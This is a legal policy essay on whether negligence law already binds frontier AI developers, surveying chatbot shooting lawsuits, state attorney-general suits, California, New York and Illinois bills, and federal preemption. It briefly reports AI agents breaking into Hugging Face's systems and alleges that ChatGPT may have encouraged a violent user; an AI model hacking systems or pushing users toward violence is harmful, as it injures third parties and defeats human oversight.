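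OpenAI addressed that claim more directly in October, when it asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Publishers use a similar defence when readers act on a book. The argument is stronger if ChatGPT merely told Ikner what any search engine would have than if it persuaded an unstable man that violence was justified. Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports that the widow of one victim had already responded to OpenAI's free speech argument.

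The claimants then amended several of the complaints. Mathur-Ashton (25 November 2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints as well, arguing that established law did not recognise the claims.

A ruling here would be more useful than *Garcia* for predicting cases about strangers, because the victims had nothing to do with ChatGPT, a user committed the crime, and the harm was physical. Florida law is also fairly favourable to strangers after *Stevens*. If OpenAI won even there because it owed the victims no duty, claimants could expect more difficulty in states where the law is less favourable.

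### The Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI also faces suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had suspended the shooter's account without telling the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that seven families sued the company in April. Thirty more people, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in federal court in San Francisco on 2 September.

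They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user's conversations a credible threat and recommended alerting the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations or politics influenced the decision. The company also says that the user opened a second account after the suspension, and that it learned of this only after the shooting.

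In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI cannot easily argue, as it did in Florida, that it knew nothing about the user, and it has relied on other defences. In September it asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had filed dozens of such requests by 18 September. If the judge accepts the argument about location, the American suits could end without any ruling on duty.

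On 18 November OpenAI argued that courts should not hold it to the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). That duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff* and rests on the relationship between therapist and patient.

OpenAI has a reasonable point about the relationship, but a court that agreed would be rejecting only one exception to the rule that nobody has to prevent other people's crimes. The claimants also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and a claim that its model made the attack more likely would not depend on *Tarasoff*. If the claimants won because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, the decision would do little for victims of users whom nobody at the company had noticed.

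### Suits by state governments

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence and gross negligence among the ten counts, along with strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's deceptive trade practices law. Florida could win on deceptive practices without a court deciding that OpenAI had a duty of care, because that claim concerns what the company told people about its product.

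In September the state went beyond seeking damages and asked the court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and to bar minors from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face intrusion and Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. The court has not yet granted the order, which would resemble ex ante regulation, except that a judge would be imposing it on one company.

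Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa presumes a duty of care and Arizona does not, but suits about misleading claims are unlikely to test that difference.

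A separate count in Iowa's suit, about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, comes closer to the large-scale risks of frontier models. Most of the private suits concern conversations with ChatGPT, where arguments about speech and users' choices help the company much more than they do against a claim about what it does with its models during testing.

### The American Law Institute's draft

Judges may eventually get some guidance on these questions from the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project led by Mark Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. Only the Institute's members and the project's participants can read the drafts, so the latest draft's position on duty is not public. The Institute scheduled a meeting on one of the drafts for 26 June 2026. A text becomes the Institute's official position only after both its Council and its members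 approve it.

Geistfeld discussed the ALI project on a podcast in May 2026, and Ballard Spahr's *AI liability comes into focus* lists duty, reasonable care and foreseeability among the topics. The podcast's host explained that a set of principles can look further ahead than a restatement (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Geistfeld had said when the project began that it would take the form of principles because there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated" (The ALI Adviser).

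This choice counts somewhat against the claim that the law is already settled. The project aims to draw on existing tort doctrines, so it could still conclude that the general duty covers AI developers. But there are too few decisions about AI to summarise, so a court that cited the project would be relying on an opinion about how old rules should apply to AI. The project also covers only bodily injury and property damage, which leaves out the financial and emotional losses that the general duty mostly doesn't cover.

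The participants will probably disagree about some things. They include Choi, Goldberg and Zipursky, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which could be defendants. Misuse may be one of the harder parts to write because Goldberg and Zipursky have criticized the *Restatement (Third)*.

### Which view the record favours

The table gives the latest reported position in the main suits as of late November 2026.

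| Suit | Court | Person harmed | Latest reported step | Ruling on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Florida | User | Settlement, January 2026 | Garcia adequately alleged a duty |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | State, California | Non-user | Coordination with eleven other cases, February 2026 | None reported |
| Soelberg estate's suit | Federal, California | User | Judge refused to halt the case, April 2026 | None reported |
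| *Doe v. OpenAI* | State, California | Non-user | Temporary order about the user's account, April 2026 | None reported |
| Florida State University suits | Federal, Florida | Non-users | OpenAI's motion against the amended claims, November 2026 | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Federal, California | Non-users | OpenAI's argument about the therapist's duty, November 2026 | None reported |
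| *Florida v. OpenAI* | State, Florida | The state's residents | State's motion for an injunction, September 2026 | None reported |

This record slightly favours the view that the general duty already covers AI developers. The only judge in the table who ruled on duty found enough to let the claim continue, and she based the duty on the release of the app. None of these courts has adopted a no-duty rule for AI companies, but that is weak evidence against such a rule because the judges in the non-user cases have not yet reached the question. When California's judges do, they can draw on *Gilead*, a recent California Supreme Court decision that limits the general duty on policy grounds.

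There is even less evidence about whether the duty restrains developers. None of these suits has reached a verdict on breach or causation. The settlement in *Garcia* suggests that a claim can be worth something once it survives a motion to dismiss, but the amount Character Technologies and Google paid is not public. OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police after Tumbler Ridge, but Canadian regulators had demanded changes and the press had reported the company's earlier silence, so fear of lawsuits may have had little influence.

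A decision on duty in the Florida State University suits would matter more than *Garcia*, whichever side won, because it would concern strangers harmed by a user's crime, and Florida law would again apply.

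## What each view implies for new statutes

People who agree that negligence law already binds frontier developers may still disagree about whether to pass a new statute. Some may conclude that it is unnecessary, others that a statute restating the duty would burden developers very little because they already have to take reasonable care.

One of the other two views is that courts will adopt no-duty rules. If so, a statute imposing a duty would give victims a claim they would otherwise lack, and a statute shielding developers would take little from victims. The other view is that the duty exists but restrains nobody, in which case restating it would be pointless. To restrain developers, legislators would have to change what victims must prove, or have officials check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

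### The reasonable-care clause in SB 1047

California nearly wrote the duty into a statute in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The clause that Choi quotes tied this protocol to the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" not to produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

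The wording implies that developers already have this duty. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also argued that people could already sue over a careless release. If he was right, the clause did not raise the standard of care, though the bill would still have changed the law in several other ways.

A negligence suit needs an injured claimant, whereas California's attorney general could have sued under SB 1047 over an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also named precautions, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, so a jury would not have had to decide whether reasonable care required them. It covered modified copies of a model as well as the original, while the common law on modified copies is unsettled. The bill would also have made it much harder for a California judge to hold that public policy supported exempting developers from a duty the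 legislature had just described.

The value of codifying the duty depends on how likely courts would otherwise be to rule that no duty exists. Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion claim, and victims have an even chance of proving breach and causation if there is a duty. A developer that is certain the duty exists expects to pay $500 million with or without a statute. One that sees a 40% chance of a no-duty ruling expects to pay $300 million without the statute and $500 million with it. A company that claims the law already binds it therefore has little basis to complain about the cost of codifying the duty, though it can still object to audits and penalties.

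Technology leaders mostly opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic got many of the amendments it had asked for and wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Choi described the reasonable-care clause as a step towards the negligence approach he favours.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it applied only to the most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. That position is hard to reconcile with relying on negligence suits alone, which begin only after somebody has been injured.

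President Trump revived the argument that existing law is enough in September 2026, when senators were negotiating a federal bill on catastrophic risks. He said existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). He was talking about the government's own powers rather than damages suits, and no American regulator can currently order a frontier developer to test its models.

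Senate aides told Reuters that the proposal would create a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. On the first of the three views, developers already had a duty of care under negligence law. But the senators seem to have meant something different. Under one version, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and sent in government auditors, even if the company had never injured anyone.

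### How a statute enters a negligence suit

A statute can affect damages suits without giving victims any new right to sue. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety law may breach its duty of care for that reason alone. This applies only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. For example, if a driver breaks the speed limit and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's lawyers do not have to prove that the speed was unreasonable, but they still have to prove that it caused the injury.

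California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, could work this way. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements, according to the Californian television station KION, are that certain developers publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents, and not retaliate against staff who report serious risks. A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it does not.

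Suppose a company's framework states that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. The company ignores this rule, and an employee sells the weights to a criminal, who uses the model to damage a hospital's computers. The hospital could argue that the company broke a safety statute by doing so. In California, such a violation would normally create a presumption of carelessness, which the company could try to rebut. If the company had instead published its framework a month late, the violation would help the hospital much less, because publishing on time would not have stopped the theft.

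One drawback is that companies have a reason to promise little, because a framework full of vague commitments is hard to violate and gives claimants little to base a case on.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports. Neither law lets people injured by a model sue under it or gives developers a defence to a negligence claim. Both laws' findings about due care are most useful against a developer who argues that public policy requires an exemption.

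A statute can matter more in states that do not presume a duty. Arizona's judges look for public policy mainly in statutes, so a federal law requiring developers to protect the public could give claimants there the duty they would otherwise lack. A California statute would do little to help them.

Compliance with a statute is ordinarily only evidence of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues noted. A developer that fully complied with SB 53 could tell the jury so, but the victim could reply that its published framework was weak. A legislature can instead make compliance a complete defence, and the disputes over safe harbors are about whether it should.

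California has also barred those who "develop, alter, or use" AI from escaping liability by claiming that the technology acted on its own (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It preserves common-law claims and makes them slightly easier to win, but it does not create a duty. Defendants can still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else.

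AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that the model caused the harm on its own, but the developer can probably still argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the model would do. The statute therefore does not address Weil's concern about malfunctions that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

### Bills that would create or widen liability

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, so most common-law claims would survive. It would settle whether a model is a product, a question that has complicated the lawsuits over chatbots. It would probably do less for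 people harmed by an internal test or the theft of a model, because in those cases the developer has not supplied a product to anyone.

Congress has not passed the bill, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Two newer bills address AI agents that break into other people's computers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced one of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act, in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. That is very close to a negligence standard. But the bill would go far beyond tort law by also making developers criminally liable, and Murphy spoke of executives facing prison.

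The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute that Ramakrishnan suggested as the basis for a new duty. Under existing negligence law, a company in Hugging Face's position might recover nothing for the cost of investigating an intrusion that damaged no data. But the Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. If the bill keeps that definition, the cost of the investigation would no longer have to count as property damage to be recoverable.

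Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley–Murphy bill as a measure on hacking incidents. Both were still proposals in November 2026. They suggest that legislators do not trust the general duty of care to cover these cases, or at least do not want to wait to find out whether it does.

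The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a broader model bill. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, a rule close to the one Weil urged courts to adopt in Noema. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from a single event or build up over any 12-month period.

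Under the bill, only companies that train or control general-purpose models above a very high computing-power threshold would be liable. It would exclude ordinary software developers, university researchers and people who only use a model. It also states that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear responsibility itself.

The model bill fits the third view best, because it removes the need to prove carelessness in the cases where that might be hardest. Someone who holds the second view could support it too, since a court cannot adopt a no-duty rule against a claim that a statute expressly creates. Counting infrastructure disruption as a catastrophe might also help where few people suffer physical harm, but only if the victims can claim their financial losses.

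### Ball's bargain and California's SB 813

Ball proposed a framework for private governance in 2025 in which government would license private bodies to set safety standards for frontier AI. A developer could choose to join one, follow its rules and earn a certificate that would protect it from tort liability when customers misused its models. The government would supervise the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that became too lax.

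He wanted private bodies to set the rules instead of a new federal agency or the courts. An agency's rules might soon be out of date. Lawsuits would leave the standard of care to judges and juries in fifty states, who would announce it only after something had gone wrong. Private bodies could hire technical staff, revise their rules quickly and compete to find better ones, and developers would know in advance what they had to do.

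A shield might also reduce companies' reluctance to investigate their own models, since worrying results would be less likely to cost them damages.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this type of exchange the "carrot" and ordinary tort liability the "stick". The "net" is a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Legislators could combine the carrot and the net, so that certified developers would be safe from lawsuits but victims would still receive some compensation. Under Ball's plan alone, some victims would have a claim only against the criminal.

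Van der Merwe and colleagues had already raised the main objection to such bargains in 2024: a company that is immune once it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it. That is a serious drawback when nobody yet knows which safety measures work, because the standard could keep companies using practices that later turn out to be inadequate. They did not rule out a conditional shield, but they thought it needed much more study. They thought it ill-advised to grant a broad, unconditional one like the protection Section 230 gives online platforms.

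Competition among the private bodies creates a related problem. Developers would choose their own certifier, so a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. Ball relies on the government to notice this and intervene, which brings back some of the need for a technically competent agency that he hoped to avoid.

Victims of misuse are also often strangers who are not party to the bargain. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the case for liability is particularly strong for harm to third parties, because they cannot negotiate with a developer beforehand. A company that buys access to a model can ask for a certificate, a lower price or a promise of compensation, but the people living near a chemical plant cannot. The Institute also thinks the case is strong for extreme risks, where best practice is too undeveloped for detailed rules. A certificate would also be least reliable for those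 risks.

California's legislature considered a bargain of this kind but rejected the immunity from liability. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 version, described the bill as giving "civil immunity" for harms caused by a certified model.

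An official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker rule, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. It would have applied to claims for personal injury and property damage. A victim could still have won, but only with evidence that the developer was careless despite the certificate. The developer holds most of that evidence, so many victims would have struggled to start building a case.

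Later amendments removed the presumption, and the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbor. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law does not require developers to hire "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate them.

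The statute has two provisions on negligence suits, which together leave common-law claims fully intact. Under the first, a company is not liable solely because it failed to meet a standard under the statute. Under the second, a company's audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a suit over harm from its AI.

This is nearly the ordinary rule about compliance, so a developer gains little. An audit could even hurt a developer in court if it identified a danger that the company then ignored. In exchange for oversight, SB 813 offers companies a piece of evidence rather than the immunity in Ball's plan. It is hard to predict whether many will volunteer for an audit on those terms.

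The law addresses some worries about lenient auditors. An auditor may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. That removes the crudest form of pressure, but the auditor still knows that an unhappy client can hire someone else next year.

### The Illinois bill

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone much further. Press reports in April 2026 said that the bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect AI companies from liability for catastrophes. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, largely confirms this. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model.

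The shield would remove liability for ordinary carelessness, displacing the general duty for the largest disasters, and would also block strict liability. Claims over reckless conduct would still be possible, but they usually require proof that the developer consciously disregarded a serious danger, which is far harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care.

Under the bill, a critical harm always requires at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Quartz (2026) is slightly off in listing the use of AI to develop such a weapon as a critical harm in itself.

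So the shield would cover a model that wrecked a power grid on its own, but not a hacker who directed a model to do it, because the hacker is human and his weapon is software. This distinction is strange, since the general duty of care is strongest when a model causes harm by itself.

The conditions for the shield are also easy to meet. The protocol must include a high-level summary of the company's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by certain European requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the bar was very low and the bill was unlikely to pass.

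The shield and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would treat large disasters in nearly opposite ways. In the table's scenario, a model malfunctions and kills people through conduct that would be criminal in a human, but does no other serious damage. The negligence results assume that the court recognises a duty and the victims can prove causation.

| Disaster | Negligence law today | Institute's model bill | Illinois SB 3444 |
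|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths, careless developer | Liable | No strict liability, because the harm is below the threshold | Liable, because the shield does not apply |
| 150 deaths, careful developer | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| 150 deaths, careless developer | Liable | Liable | Not liable, if it met the conditions |
| 150 deaths, reckless developer | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer would have to compensate the families of 60 victims but might owe nothing to the families of 150. The larger disaster is the one people most want the developer to prevent, though supporters could argue that it is also the only one of the two that threatens to bankrupt the company.

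OpenAI said it supported approaches like SB 3444 because they focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. But the bill's shield against negligence claims is useful only if such claims might succeed. OpenAI's support is therefore some evidence that its lawyers take the general duty of care seriously, although companies also back bills to prevent worse ones.

A rival bill in Illinois, SB 3261, set its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries and covered harm from a developer's storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, for which negligence law usually gives no remedy.

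SB 3444 never reached a full Senate vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official record, shows that it missed its last committee deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. Bills sent there often go no further, though the committee can revive them.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Tort law is state law, so a federal statute could remove the general duty nationwide, even if its drafters did not have negligence suits in mind. Whether it does can depend on a few words in the statute.

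In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that common-law duties count as "requirements" under a federal statute that barred states from imposing requirements different from the federal ones on medical devices. A patient injured by a burst catheter therefore could not sue over its design. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a similar statute on boats barred a differing state "law or regulation", but the court allowed a negligence claim over a propeller death, partly because the statute expressly preserved common-law liability.

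The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, raises the same problem. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill's original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

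The word "obligations" is close in meaning to "requirements". If a state court held for the first time that reasonable care includes an outside audit, a developer could argue that the court had created a new obligation in a prohibited area. But the bill also preserves generally applicable law, and negligence law is a clear example. Most claims would probably survive, particularly those over weak security or a careless test.

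The bill is moving towards stronger protection for state law. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would make federal rules a floor (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). More protective state laws would stand. She had not published the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how the floor would apply to a jury's verdict.

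The Senate proposal might be more dangerous to claimants. Part of it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If "laws" includes the common law, families of people killed in an epidemic could lose their negligence claims and would gain no right to sue under a federal duty that only the government could enforce.

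Preemption would give companies one set of rules instead of many. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Tort law also differs from state to state. Congress could make the rules uniform without weakening liability by creating a federal claim.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about when federal rules displace laws such as Colorado's. Both measures concern state laws written specifically for AI. Neither repeals the general duty of care, and a president cannot repeal it by executive order.

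The table shows where the main measures stood at the end of November 2026.

| Measure | Effect on the duty | Status | Do common-law claims survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Would have stated it for the largest models | Vetoed, September 2024 | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | Leaves it in place and adds transparency | In force | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Leaves it in place and adds transparency | In force from January 2027 | Yes |
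| California AB 316 | Removes a defence | In force | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Leaves it in place and makes audits relevant evidence | In force from January 2027 | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Would add a federal product liability claim | Pending in Congress | Yes, unless they conflict with the federal law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Would add liability for hacking by agents | Pending in Congress | Probably |
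| Institute's model bill | Would add strict liability for catastrophes | Proposal only | Probably |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would remove it for certain catastrophes | Stalled in committee | Not for those catastrophes, unless the developer was reckless |
| FRONTIER Act | Would add federal rules and limit some state ones | Pending and under revision | Mostly, under the clause on general law |

### Regulation alongside liability

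Ramakrishnan et al. (2024) accept that the duty exists but still want rules that apply before any harm occurs, partly because victims may not know whom to sue. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or which company developed it. She then cannot sue that company, and it gets no signal from her loss. Other harms, such as election interference, may give no individual a claim.

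Lawsuits can also take years to reach judgment, and settlements leave few rulings for others to follow. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so the first appellate decision on a safeguard might come long after the industry has abandoned it.

One argument for new statutes draws on the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose several companies could release similar models, each with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. Each release then has an expected cost of $100 million, but the companies' own estimates of the risk range from 0.2% to 3%. The most optimistic company expects to pay only $20 million in damages, so liability deters it least, although it is the company that most needs restraining. A rule that requires every developer to take certain precautions applies regardless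 of what each one believes about its own model's risk.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability even under a good regulatory regime. Regulators may fall behind the technology or grow too close to the companies they supervise, and a lobbyist cannot easily influence courts in fifty states. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to obey rules even when an inspector would never notice a violation, and it can push them to do more than the rules require, because compliance is not a complete defence.

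A statute could make the two systems fit together. Legislators could specify what reasonable care includes, such as testing for misuse, protecting the weights of dangerous models and properly discussing the risks before a release. They could require developers to investigate and document dangers, and count that work as evidence of care, which would address the fear that research only helps plaintiffs' lawyers. They could also require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer might charge a careless company more, and the company would find that harder to ignore than a lawsuit that may never come. The three authors doubt, however, whether insurers could price risks so large and uncertain.

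No statute now in force does all this. SB 53 requires companies to disclose their plans but largely lets them decide what the plans contain, and SB 813 provides for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The FRONTIER Act would come closest because its audits would be mandatory.

### What a panel of experts thought

Many specialists doubt that compulsory rules are achievable. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND study (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), surveyed 24 American experts in AI technology and policy using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can change its answers after seeing the others' responses. Over three rounds, the experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures, mainly on whether each was desirable and feasible for making an AI catastrophe less likely.

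The panel rated most categories as uncertain on both counts and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The two most promising categories were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising. Liability is in neither group in Romanosky and colleagues' summary, so the study gives no strong support for either making tort law central or discarding it.

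The preference for finding and disclosing risks fits Ramakrishnan's concern about companies that would rather not know, but the panel's dislike of mandatory audits fits his proposals less well. Romanosky and colleagues also recommend legal safe harbors for researchers, who may risk a lawsuit when they probe a company's model for flaws. These differ greatly from safe harbors for companies, and could even help victims by revealing more evidence of carelessness.

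The panel had only 24 people, and a Delphi study records informed opinion rather than testing what works. A more important limitation is that the experts answered in January and February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

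The panel could still be right. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in the same election, and any of those states could write its own version of the duty or of a shield against it.
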